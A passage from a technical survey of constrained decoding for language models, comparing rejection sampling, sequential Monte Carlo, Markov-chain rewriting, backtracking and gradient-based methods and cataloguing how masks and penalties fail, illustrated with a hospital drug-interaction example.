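*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) applies rejection sampling to single tokens. The decoder draws a token from the model's unaltered probabilities and checks only that token. If the token fails, the decoder removes it and draws again from the rest. The accepted token has exactly the distribution that a full mask would give. In the drug example, the decoder draws "true" or "false" nine times in ten and needs one check. Otherwise it draws "probably", removes it and needs a second check,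 so the average is 1.1 checks.

The average number of failed draws is the sum of p(v)/(p(v) + α) over all forbidden tokens v, where p(v) is the probability of v and α is the feasible mass, the total probability of the permitted tokens. A forbidden token adds noticeably to this average only if its probability is comparable to α. Few tokens are that likely, so the method stays fast even when α is small.

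It does not reveal α, which the weights require, but it can estimate it. After accepting a token, the decoder keeps drawing until it finds a permitted token again, which may be the same one. The estimate is

α̂ = (1 − ψ)/(n + 1),

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens that failed before the first success, and n is the number of failures in both searches. In the drug example there are three possibilities:

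| What the decoder draws | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.81 | 1 |
| "Probably" fails in the second search | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| "Probably" fails in the first search | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The average is 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.9, the true feasible mass. A single estimate can be far off, but sequential Monte Carlo only requires the estimates to be right on average.

In a test with complicated text patterns, checking the whole vocabulary took 6.91 seconds per text, while drawing and checking tokens one at a time took 0.13 seconds, about 50 times less. The one-at-a-time method typically checked two or three tokens per step. Its accuracy was 99.3%, compared with 97.8% for the full check. The full check ran a slow checker on every token, so the test doesn't show that the one-at-a-time method is faster than engines such as XGrammar, which prepare most of their checks in advance.

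Lipkin and colleagues then used this sampler inside sequential Monte Carlo with five particles. They compared it with letting the model write ten complete texts and discarding the invalid ones:

| Task | Model alone | Token rejection, one text | Ten texts, filtered | Full method, five particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| JSON | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.903 |
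| Goal inference | 0.032 | 0.18 | 0.205 | 0.528 |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.568 |
| Text patterns | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.990 |

The weights did not improve results for molecules and text patterns. In these two tasks, the checker accepted an unfinished text only if a valid ending existed, so a single text seldom ran into a dead end. The checkers for the other tasks were less strict, and the particles helped there. On SQL, filtering ten free texts worked about as well as the full method and took 2.8 seconds per question instead of 5.3.

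### Cutting and rewriting a valid text

A Markov chain improves one text in a series of steps instead of comparing several. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* starts from a text written under a mask and repeats the following:

1. Choose a position in the text and delete everything after it.
2. Let the model write a new ending under the mask.
3. Accept the new text or go back to the old one.

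The acceptance probability follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule. If y is the current text, y′ the proposal and r(y′ | y) the probability of proposing y′ from y, the program accepts with probability

min(1, p(y′) r(y | y′) / (p(y) r(y′ | y))).

Z cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator. Once the texts follow the target distribution, the rule makes moves from y to y′ as frequent as moves from y′ to y, so further steps leave the distribution unchanged.

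In the simplest variant, the program deletes the whole text at every step. The ratio is then the importance weight of the new text divided by that of the old one. In the five-digit example, a move from 00000 to 10101 has a ratio of 16, so the program always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 26.6% after one step, 15.6% after two, 6.9% after five and 5.9% after ten.

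The program must sometimes delete the whole text, because if it always kept the first digit, a string that began with 0 could never become anything but 00000. When this condition is met, the distance from the target never increases, and it approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

This guarantee gives no bound on the number of steps needed. Suppose 0.4% of a model's free texts are valid, as with the SQLite files. Half of these begin with a rare opening, after which the model never makes a mistake, and half with the usual opening, which nearly always leads to an error. The target gives each opening a probability of 50%. The mask allows both, so masked sampling produces the rare opening only 0.2% of the time. Ten steps from a masked start produce eleven texts, and the chance that at least one has the rare opening is about 2%. The output would be valid every time, but its distribution would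 be almost as far from the target as under the plain mask. The chain would also look settled, because the opening would hardly ever change.

On 36 small benchmark problems, the chains came closer to the target than the plain mask did. After ten steps, their approximate divergence from the target was lower by a factor of 5.1 with full rewrites and 2.1 with cuts at random positions.

The researchers also used the texts as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running software on many varied inputs. After an hour, the fuzzer had reached 33.7% of SQLite's code branches when it started from the best chain's texts, compared with 28.3% when it started from the mask's. With only two steps, the chains did about as well as the mask. The best chain was more likely to cut where the model was uncertain. It was not the chain closest to the target, so small remaining differences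 in distance evidently mattered less than the kind of variety the chain produced.

### Accepting by the change in energy

If the model rewrites the ending without a mask, the acceptance rule becomes simpler. The proposal already has the model's own probabilities, so they cancel against p(y) and p(y′), and what remains is

min(1, exp(E(y) − E(y′))).

Here, E is only the added penalty. The program always accepts a text that breaks fewer rules. With λ = 2, it accepts a text with one more violation 13.5% of the time. Any program that reads finished text can supply the energy, including the checker for the drug facts.

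Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, in a method they call Energy-Based Decoding. They apply the method to models that have not been trained to follow instructions, and they take the energy from a reward model, a network trained to score answers. The program generates four answers, starts from the best one, and tries 12 times to rewrite an ending.

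With Qwen3-8B-Base, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended instructions, rose from 8.8 to 44.5, and accuracy on MATH500 rose from 69.0% to 79.2%. The average time per question increased from 12 to 128 seconds on three tests with checkable answers and from 21 to 415 seconds on open-ended ones. The main comparison does not test the chain against picking the best of an equal number of separate answers with the same reward model, so it is unclear how much the chain itself contributes.

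The outputs are also not exact samples from the target. Sampling takes only twelve steps from a deliberately good start, so the outputs still favor high rewards. The possible cuts are the boundaries between 12 equal blocks of the current answer, so they shift when its length changes. The cancellation requires the return move to be equally likely, and after such a shift this no longer holds exactly. Finally, Wang and colleagues divide the rewards by the standard deviation of the first four answers' rewards. If those four answers score almost the same, a small difference in reward gets a very large weight.

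### Going back when the likely tokens fail

*AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a mask causing a model to write the wrong code. The task is to find the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0, a machine learning library. Without a mask, the model gives a probability of 57.4% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19.2% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and only 0.2% to `matrix_power`, a different operation. A mask allows the opening "matrix" because several valid names share it, but then blocks "rank", so the model writes `matrix_power` with a probability of 57.7%.

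AdapTrack goes back and reconsiders earlier tokens in such cases. When the checker blocks "rank", it removes 99.6% of the probability at that point. AdapTrack then calculates that "matrix" should have had a probability of 0.55% instead of 60.5%. It keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.5, or about 0.9%, and otherwise replaces it, most likely with the beginning of `linalg`.

In the five-digit example, the program would reconsider an opening 0 after each further digit, until the probability of that 0 had fallen from 1/2 to the target of 1/17. AdapTrack treats branches as valid until it has explored them, and the published proof covers the relative probabilities of the texts it has explored.

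The researchers tested four code models on 419 functions from an old version of TensorFlow, another machine learning library. The new version offers these functions only under longer names. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B gave the right new name in 7.2% of cases without a constraint, 18.4% with a mask and 54.9% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, it scored 21.7%, 35.6% and 49.3%, respectively.

The gains were smaller on general programming. The same model solved 65.4% of the HumanEval problems without a constraint, 64.2% with a type checker applied as a mask, and 69.2% with the type checker applied through AdapTrack. Backtracking helps most when the model's most probable answer is forbidden and the next most probable one begins differently. AdapTrack accepts only pass-or-fail checks, so it cannot directly use a graded penalty.

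### Redrawing a draft under a logical formula

Ahmed and colleagues start from a complete draft that may violate the constraint. For each position, they compute the probability of every possible token, given the rest of the draft. Treating the positions as independent gives a much simpler distribution over texts similar to the draft. They then compile the constraint into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, which lets them sample valid texts exactly from this distribution. They draw several texts, apply importance weights to correct for the simplification, and pick among them.

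Every output satisfies the formula. As with the other weighted methods, the proportions become correct only as the number of drafts approaches infinity. The published algorithm also scores every variant of the draft that differs from it in one token, which would be about 2.56 million variants for a 20-token draft and a vocabulary of 128,000.

One test banned a list of offensive words from the output of Llama 3 8B. The share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 38.3% to 32.4% when a mask blocked the words, and to 28.0% with the new method. A mask acts only when a banned word is about to appear, and by then the sentence may already be hostile. The new method redraws the draft, so it can also change the earlier words.

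The method also solved every 9×9 Sudoku in a test with ten empty cells per puzzle. A proper Sudoku has only one valid solution, so the result is little evidence of how well the method chooses among valid texts.

### Following the gradient of an energy

All the methods so far use only the energy's value. If the energy is differentiable, its gradient also shows which small changes would lower it. Gradients require continuous inputs, but tokens are discrete, so two methods from 2022 temporarily replaced the text with continuous values.

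*COLD Decoding (2022)* represents every position by a list of adjustable numbers, a "soft" token. It adds up weighted energies for fluency and for the constraints, then repeats the update

ỹ ← ỹ − η∇E(ỹ) + noise,

where ỹ is the soft text and η the size of the step. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. At the end, the program converts the numbers into real tokens. MuCoLa, the method in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models (2022)*, instead moves the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents tokens, and shifts each result to the nearest real token.

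*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) showed that neither COLD nor MuCoLa converges to its stated target. COLD samples from a distribution over all soft texts, nearly all of which correspond to no real text, and that distribution can be entirely different from the one over real texts. MuCoLa uses only the slope of the energy at real tokens. Two energy functions can have the same slopes there but different values, so the slopes do not determine which text should be more probable.

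Du and colleagues tested the samplers on a toy model with two tokens, where they could compute the target distribution exactly. COLD's samples were far from the target distribution, and MuCoLa's came close for some step sizes but never matched it. In principle, adding a Metropolis–Hastings step corrects this mismatch. Their corrected samplers generally produced more fluent text and followed the constraints better.

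A symbolic rule gives these methods no useful gradient. The enzyme rule returns 1 if the text says the pair is safe and 0 if it does not. It has no value at a point one tenth of the way from "false" to "true", because that point is not a word. If a developer extends the rule by assigning each such point to the nearest word, the energy is flat nearly everywhere and jumps at the border between words. Its gradient is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jump, so the rule would have no effect on the updates. A smooth substitute, such as a trained classifier or a graded truth value, has a gradient, but the sampler then follows the substitute instead of the rule, even where the substitute is wrong.

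*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) describes a method that avoids soft text but still needs gradients. In each round, the program uses the constraint's gradient at the current text to draw a guide token for each position. The model then writes the whole text again, while the decoder penalises each candidate token by the squared distance between its embedding and that of the guide token. After several rounds, the program returns the text that best meets the constraint.

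They compared it with COLD, MuCoLa and BOLT, a 2023 method that adjusts continuous biases. The sentiment score is an outside classifier's average probability that a text has a positive tone. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

| Method | Positive sentiment | Perplexity | Keyword included | Perplexity with keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
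| COLD | 0.670 | 15.9 | 100% | 242 |
| MuCoLa | 0.899 | 34.8 | 100% | 475 |
| BOLT | 0.878 | 9.9 | 99.1% | 32.0 |
| Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing | 0.975 | 11.8 | 99.0% | 23.4 |

The two older methods always included the keyword, but their text was barely fluent. The new method was also faster than BOLT, generating 23 tokens per second compared with 9.5. Pynadath and Zhang had to use a differentiable version of a word-overlap score to get a gradient for the keywords, although an ordinary program can check for a keyword instantly. They have not tested the method with several constraints at once.

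SConE uses a gradient to estimate the look-ahead term. For each likely next token, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, have a helper model quickly fill in a continuation s. They then compute the average embedding ē of many similar continuations without generating them. With e(s) for the embedding of s, they estimate the average score of these continuations as

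φ(s) + ∇φ(s) · (ē − e(s)),

where φ is a classifier's probability that the text has the desired property. The decoder reweights each token by its estimate. A single classifier run thus stands in for many continuations, provided that φ is nearly linear around s. SConE's outputs met constraints on toxicity, sentiment and topic with more than 95% probability. No later step corrects errors in the estimates, and a yes-or-no rule would again have no useful gradient.

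### Cost, energies and exactness

In this table, "any" energy includes a symbolic rule that returns only a number.

| Method | Cost of one output | Energies it accepts | Exactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1/Z complete texts on average | Any with a known lower limit | Exact |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Several texts side by side, with rule checks along the way | Any that can score unfinished text | Exact in the limit of many texts |
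| Adaptive weighted rejection | Usually two or three checks per token | Pass-or-fail checks of unfinished text | Same token distribution as a mask; whole texts exact in the limit when combined with sequential Monte Carlo |
| Markov chain under a mask | One text plus one rewrite per step | Hard constraints that a mask can enforce | Exact in the limit of many steps |
| Energy-Based Decoding | Four answers and 12 rewrites | Any score of a finished text | Approximate |
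| AdapTrack | One text plus the parts it rewrites | Pass-or-fail checks of unfinished text | Proved for explored texts |
| Locally constrained resampling | Several drafts and the scoring of their one-token variants | Logical formulas that compile to a circuit | Always valid; proportions exact in the limit of many drafts |
| SConE | One quick continuation per candidate token | Differentiable scores | Approximate |
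| COLD and MuCoLa | Many gradient steps over the whole text | Differentiable scores | Not exact even in the limit |
| Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing | One gradient and one complete rewrite per round | Differentiable scores | Approximate |

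## What each kind of steering guarantees, and how it fails

Exact sampling ensures that texts appear in the intended proportions. The hospital also needs to receive a reply, its software must be able to read every reply, and dangerous mistakes should be rare. People who call a decoder's output "guaranteed" may mean any of these.

### Four guarantees

- **Validity:** every finished output satisfies the constraint.
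- **Completion:** the model finishes within the token limit.
- **Proportion:** outputs follow the whole-text target.
- **Rarity:** outputs that break the rule are possible but uncommon.

| Method | Validity | Completion | Proportion | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask that allows only completable prefixes | Yes | No | No | No violations in finished outputs |
| Mask that also counts the remaining tokens | Yes | Yes | No | No violations |
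| Logit shift at each step | No | No | No | Depends on the model and the rule |
| Rejection sampling, hard constraint | Yes | Only with unlimited attempts | Yes | No violations |
| Rejection sampling, finite penalty | No | Only with unlimited attempts | Yes | Rate follows from λ |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, finite penalty | No | No | In the limit of many particles | Approaches the same rate |

Improving one of these does not necessarily improve another. In function-calling tests by Dang and colleagues, raising the number of particles from 4 to 16 under an ordinary mask increased the share of valid JSON only from 95.3% to 95.4%. More particles bring the proportions closer to the target, but hardly helped the model finish in time.

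A guarantee also covers only the property the constraint describes. Maninger and colleagues' constraint eliminated illegal web addresses and arguments, but the share of programs that ran at all fell from 92% to 81% when the model had to find the address itself. The number of correct calls still rose, because the constraint prevented more errors than it caused.

### How often a penalised rule is still broken

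Let v be the share of the unmodified model's texts that break a rule. Under the whole-text target, a penalty multiplies the weight of each such text by exp(−λ) and leaves the others unchanged. The offending texts then have a total weight of v exp(−λ) and the others a total of 1 − v, so

violation rate = v exp(−λ) / (v exp(−λ) + 1 − v).

With v = 0.3 and λ = 3, this is 0.015/0.715, or 2.1%. Solving for λ gives the weight that reduces the rate to r:

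λ = log(v/(1 − v)) + log((1 − r)/r).

Reducing the violation rate to 0.1% requires λ = 6.1 if the model breaks the rule 30% of the time without steering, and λ = 13.8 if it breaks the rule 99.9% of the time. In the second case, rejection sampling needs about 1,000 attempts for each text it keeps. If each further violation in a text adds another penalty of λ, the true rate is lower than the formula gives.

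The formula assumes exact sampling from the target distribution over whole texts, so it does not cover a decoder that shifts logits token by token. Suppose 30% of replies begin with a phrase after which every continuation breaks the rule. The penalty applies only after that phrase, when it lowers every token's logit by the same amount and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. The violation rate stays at 30% for any λ, whereas the formula gives 2.1% for λ = 3.

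Local steering can also produce fewer violations than the formula predicts. Suppose a text contains two choices, each breaking the rule half the time, and the penalty applies once per text. The unmodified model then breaks the rule in 75% of texts. With λ = 3, the formula gives 13.0%, but local steering gives 9.3% because it reduces the risk at both choices. The formula is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for local steering, so a developer has to measure the rate. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 outputs without a single violation.

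### The cost of a wrong rule

Suppose the unmodified model gives the right answer 90% of the time, but a faulty rule counts that answer as a violation. The table compares this risk with the benefit of a correct rule that the model would otherwise break 30% of the time. Both columns assume exact sampling.

| Weight λ | Violations left if the rule is right | Right answers left if the rule is wrong |
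|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 90% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 76.8% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 30.9% |
| 6.1 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Infinite (a mask) | 0% | 0% |

A mask makes the right answer impossible, while a shift only lowers its odds. But a weight high enough to make violations very rare suppresses the right answer almost as completely. If decoding is greedy and the answer is a single token, any weight λ above ln 9 ≈ 2.2 removes it, as a mask would.

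*Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (2026) measured the effect of wrong rules in a simpler setting. A hidden Markov model labeled the steps of an activity, and these steps always occurred in the same order. The search for the best labels was exact, so the errors cannot come from the approximations that language models require.

| Order rule supplied | Correct labels | Obeyed the supplied rules | Obeyed the true rules |
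|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| None | 98.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Two activities swapped | 92.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Contradictory | No output | No output | No output |

Leaving the rule out did little harm because the model usually got the order right by itself. A developer who checked outputs only against the swapped rule would have seen a perfect score. This difference between a missing rule and a swapped one depends on the model, since a missing rule would do far more harm if the model often got the order wrong.

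A rule can also be wrong because it leaves out a legitimate answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a mask allowing only the names of ten tools rules out the answer "no tool". The model must then call a tool even when it needs none, unless the developer adds "none" to the list.

### Valid programs that a type checker rejects

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the TypeScript checker by Mündler and colleagues on six models. The checker allows most of TypeScript but not, for example, calls to functions defined later in the file. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without the checker and 72.3% with it. In every comparison, the models did at least as well without it.

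One program had to count palindromes, numbers that read the same backwards. Without the mask, the model called a function `isPalindrome` and defined it below. With the mask, it could write `is` but not `Palindrome`, because `isPalindrome` was not defined yet. It completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in test for invalid numbers, and then defined a function `isN` that the program never called. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the same substitution led the model to repeat itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

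These results seem to contradict those of Nagy and colleagues, who found that the same checker raised the number of programs that compiled. But they chose tasks that a small part of TypeScript can solve, used weaker models and did not test whether the programs were correct. Qwen2.5-32B's unconstrained programs already compiled 98.1% of the time, so the checker had few errors left to prevent.

Even a rule about spacing can make a model's output much less accurate. Biagiola and colleagues had models write TOML, a configuration file format in which `name = 1` and `name=1` mean the same thing. They compared a complete grammar with versions that each forbade one optional feature. The table shows the share of outputs identical to the reference document.

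| Mask | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most and did not help the largest. Forbidding one space, which doesn't change what a document can express, lowered the largest model's score by 97%, and nearly all its outputs hit the time or token limit. Forbidding all optional spaces hurt that model less, perhaps because `name=1` is a common style and `name= 1` is not.

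A developer can find such errors before using the mask by running the checker on outputs known to be valid. The type checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without a mask. Maninger and colleagues wrote 125 test cases for their rules, some that the rules had to accept and others that they had to reject. The cases to reject matter too, because the researchers found that models exploit small loopholes in the rules.

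### Wording the scorer does not recognise

A scorer can miss a violation that is worded unexpectedly. Suppose 60% of the hospital model's replies say the two drugs are safe. In 50% it uses the word "safe", which the scorer detects, and in 10% it uses a phrase such as "there is no cause for concern", which the scorer misses. The other 40% are correct. With λ = 3 and exact sampling, the detected errors fall to 4.7%, but the undetected ones rise to 19.1% because they gain part of the probability that the detected errors lose. The measured violation rate would be 4.7%, although 23.8% of the replies are wrong.

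Steering also changes the share of errors that the scorer misses. The scorer catches five out of six errors before steering but only one in five afterwards. A developer should therefore test the scorer on steered outputs, with people or a separate program judging them.

The opposite mistake is to reject a correct answer because its form is unfamiliar. Nagy and colleagues checked 600 outputs written without their equivalence rules and found eight that were arguably equivalent to the original program, though not under those rules. That is a low rate, but most of the 600 outputs were wrong, so the eight make up a larger share of the correct ones.

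### Violations noticed too late, and dead ends

The model's first mistake may come long before the token that breaks a rule. In one of Nagy and colleagues' tests, for example, a program declared a constant and tried to change it several lines later. Logging the feasible mass helps to find such cases. If it suddenly drops close to zero, the model has given nearly all its probability to tokens that the mask forbids, and a developer can look for the earlier choice that led there.

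In a true dead end, no permitted token remains. This cannot happen if the mask allows only prefixes that can be completed, but a looser check or a limited search can cause it. In a test on gene sequences, *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* used a search that kept 32 partial answers. The search found no valid answer in 8 of 600 attempts with one neural network and 28 of 600 with another, although one always existed and an exact search always found one. Contradictory rules are a different problem because no valid text exists. When a finite automaton represents the rules, a program can check for this before generation.

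### Text that never ends

A mask can permit every token the model writes and still keep the output from reaching a natural ending. Li and colleagues stopped their system after 1,500 tokens, and every failure was an output that reached this limit. In one, the model finished a calculation and then started to write a comment, which the language forbids. Comments in many languages begin with two slashes, but the mask accepted the first slash as a division sign and blocked the second. The model then tried the two hyphens that begin a comment in Lua, and the mask accepted only the first, as a minus sign. The model kept adding lines of meaningless arithmetic until it reached the limit.

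*Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) describes a similar failure. A pattern may require some letters, then the word "cat", then more letters. The mask always allows another letter before "cat", so the model may never write the word. GPT-2 Large satisfied such patterns only 20.5% of the time with a mask.

Cut-off outputs are easy to recognise by their length. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) tested a grammar constraint on diffusion language models, which can fill in a text in any order. Every invalid output had reached the length limit, and the model had typically repeated spaces or line breaks. Cut-off outputs may also explain some of the failures in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), where masks improved syntactic correctness for most models and tasks but usually left it below 100%.

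Outlines limited its default whitespace pattern to a single space to prevent endless spaces. Given the TOML results, this seems safer than forbidding spaces, but it does not stop other kinds of repetition. Counting the remaining tokens ensures a valid ending, but the text before it may still be repetitive.

Masks do not always make outputs longer. In *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026), two Qwen models often exceeded the token limit without a mask, but did so less often with one. A mask that blocks long explanations can remove more tokens from the output than repetition adds.

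### Penalties that are too strong

A rule against false claims does not penalise a reply that makes no claim. Suppose the model calls the drugs safe in 90% of replies, warns against them in 4%, and says only "Please consult your doctor" in 6%. With λ = 6 and exact sampling, false claims fall to 2% of replies, but 59% are now evasive and only 39% contain the warning. Someone who checked only the violation rate would judge this a success.

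A strong constraint can also make text less fluent. In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, a hard constraint on the diffusion model LLaDA raised its perplexity from 23.9 to 222.8, and many of its outputs were incoherent. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) detects such damage by having a language model rate fluency and the presence of the desired concept separately, each from 0 to 2. The hospital would need a third rating for whether the reply answers the question.

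Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, reports a more extreme collapse. The method was meant to make TinyLlama, a small open model, write like *Don Quixote* by adding λ times each token's log-probability, estimated from short word sequences in the book, to the model's logits. Perplexity under the unmodified model fell from 43 to 21 at λ = 0.1 but rose above 2,400 at λ = 0.9. The text also became less like the book, as the share of its token pairs that occur in *Don Quixote* fell from 47.8% to 14.1%.

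The formula itself could explain this result, which Ahmed takes as evidence that steering with logits is fragile. Log-probabilities are negative, so the method lowers the logits of words that the book uses in the current context. It leaves the logits of tokens without an entry for that context unchanged, so words that the book does not use there gain probability. A larger λ makes this worse. If the code follows the published formula, the experiment tested a penalty on the desired style and provides little evidence about how strong a correct shift can be.

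### Errors in the settings

A penalty's strength can depend on whether the decoder applies it before or after the temperature. Subtracting 2 before applying a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as subtracting 4 afterward, which gives "true" a probability of 6.8% in the drug example with the format mask. If the decoder applies the temperature first and then subtracts 2, the probability is 35%.

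Filtering can remove every token that obeys the rule before the rule applies. Suppose a top-k filter keeps 50 tokens, and the only token that obeys the rule ranks 51st. No finite shift can bring that token back, so the model will break the rule. If the rule were applied as a mask instead of a shift, no tokens would remain.

Checking every token may be slow, so developers have a reason to narrow the list to the most probable tokens first. *Chandomitra* (2025), a system for writing Sanskrit verse, checks only the 25 most probable tokens against the metre, and splitting text into syllables still takes 90% of its running time. If none of the 25 passes, such a system can check less probable tokens.

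### Signs and tests

| Failure | Visible sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | Perfect compliance, but more wrong answers | Run the rule on outputs known to be correct |
| Missing rule | The same kind of error keeps passing | Run the rules on examples they should reject |
| Unrecognised wording | Few reported violations, but readers find more | Have people judge a sample of steered outputs |
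| Late detection | Comments, blank lines or odd substitutes after a blocked token | Log the feasible mass and trace sudden drops |
| Dead end | No output, or a penalty on every token | Check before generation that a valid text exists |
| Repetition or cut-off | Length exactly equal to the limit | Parse every output and count those that hit the limit |
| Excessive penalty | Evasive or broken text | Raise λ in steps and rate compliance, fluency and usefulness separately |
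| Penalty that cancels | Identical probabilities with and without steering | Compare the two at a single step |
| Wrong order of settings | Effect changes with temperature or k | Calculate one small example by hand and compare |

These tests should compare steered and unsteered outputs from the same prompts. Otherwise, a change in the prompt could explain the difference, as in the dispute over whether format masks reduce accuracy.

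### Combining a mask, a shift and a final check

No single method suits every rule, but a developer can combine them according to how certain each rule is. For the hospital, this could work as follows:

1. A mask enforces the JSON syntax and allows only "true" or "false" in the "safe" field. The hospital's own software defines this format, so the rule is certain.
2. A shift of 2.94 lowers the logit of "true" when the solver reports an interaction, if the solver is right 95% of the time. The mask still allows "true", and the decoder applies no filter before the shift.
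3. When the reply is complete, a program parses it, checks that it was not cut off, and compares any explanation with the value of the "safe" field.

If the check fails, the system can discard the reply, try again, or pass the case to a pharmacist. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model was told where the error was and given a pattern for what should come next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 80 sets of game scripts with such corrections but no mask, and 38 of them scored at least 90 out of 100. Qwen2.5-Coder, with a mask and the same kind of correction, wrote 33 that scored that high, although it failed less often overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the scoring, so it may have favoured its own work.

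The final check should not reject every reply that contradicts the solver. The shift leaves 9.5% of replies saying "true" to allow for solver errors, and rejecting them all would have the same effect as a mask. The program can instead flag these replies for a pharmacist to review.

A check also helps little if it has the same weaknesses as the scorer. In the example with unrecognised wording, 23.8% of the steered replies were wrong. A final check with the same scorer would remove only the errors it recognises, leaving 20% of the remaining replies wrong. An independent check that catches 90% of the errors would leave only 3% of the remaining replies wrong.

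A passed check guarantees that the text parses and that the program's interpretation of it satisfies the stated rules. The program may still have misinterpreted the text, the facts may be wrong, and statements the rules don't cover may be false. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) gives examples from school-level mathematics in which the output had the required format but the model failed to copy its final answer correctly into the answer field. A program could detect the mismatch only if it also read the reasoning.

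Nor does a check restore the intended proportions. If masked decoding produces one valid answer far too often, every copy of that answer passes.

### Changing the text without changing the model

All these methods change what a model writes but not what its parameters encode. In the drug example, the unmodified model still gives "true" a probability of 0.6. If another application uses the model without the solver, or asks the question in a form that the rules do not cover, the mistake returns. The model may also use the same wrong association in its reasoning before it reaches the field that the decoder controls.

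Further training can change the parameters, but it has its own side effects. Biagiola and colleagues trained two models with a reward for code that passed the type checker. On HumanEval, the share of unmasked programs that passed the checker rose from 72% to 92%. Qwen2.5-32B's score with the mask rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unmasked score of 82.0%. Gemma-2-2B's unmasked score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%, probably because the reward depended only on whether the types fitted, not on whether the program gave correct answers.

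The main argument for explicit rules is that people can inspect and revise them. If the hospital learns that drug A does not inhibit the enzyme after all, a pharmacist can delete one line from the solver's program, and the next reply will reflect the change. Maninger and colleagues chose not to fine-tune their models partly because web services keep changing, which would soon make the training out of date. Their program can generate new rules whenever a service publishes a new specification.

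This advantage applies only to the parts of the system that people can read. A pharmacist can check a fact about an enzyme but can't easily check a trained classifier that extracts claims from prose. Large sets of rules are also hard to review, and some of the specifications that Maninger and colleagues used run to more than 76,000 lines. A pharmacist who corrects the rule learns nothing about why the model preferred "true".
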